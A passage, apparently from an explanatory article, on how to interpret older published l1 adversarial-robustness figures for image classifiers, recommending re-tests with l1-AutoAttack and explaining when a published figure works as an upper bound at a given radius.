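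All three papers are mainly about testing, so they are limited evidence of how defence papers report l1 results. The 2023 defence paper by Jiang and colleagues used AutoAttack for its l1 claims, but only its CIFAR-10 figures use the same radius as Croce and Hein's.

### What to do with an old figure

The best option is to run l1-AutoAttack on the original model, if it has been released. The model is often easy to get. RobustBench can download a classifier by name, such as "Carmon2019Unlabeled", with a few lines of code, and Croce and Hein found most of the other models they used on the authors' own pages or on the reviewing site OpenReview. At the speed they measured, the ten runs of l1-APGD in l1-AutoAttack would take at most four and a half minutes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18. It helps to check clean accuracy against the published value first, and to run any rival classifier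 on the same images.

If a model isn't available to re-test, its published figure can still serve as an upper bound on its robust accuracy. MSD's published 53.0% is well below the 60.3% that the classifier trained with l1-APGD scores under l1-AutoAttack. MSD scored lower even though its test was weaker, so a re-test is very unlikely to change the order. AMOC's 59.63% is also below 60.3%, but the gap is smaller than the sampling error. When the old figure is the higher of the two, we can't tell from them which classifier is more robust.

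An upper bound at one radius also holds at every larger radius but not at smaller ones, so the printed radius has to be right. For example, the 55.0% for Madaan and colleagues' classifier is a valid bound at radius 12 but not at the 7.84 printed in their paper.

Figures from papers that don't state their radius or pixel scale are best set aside, because they are bounds on an unknown quantity. RoCL's 81.18% is also best set aside. Its radius is stated, but the original model isn't available, and the bound is so loose that it hardly narrows the range of possible values. The 15.1% for the retrained network can't simply replace that figure, but it shows what the published code produced when someone else trained a classifier with it. That is more useful than the original figure to anyone who wants to use the method.
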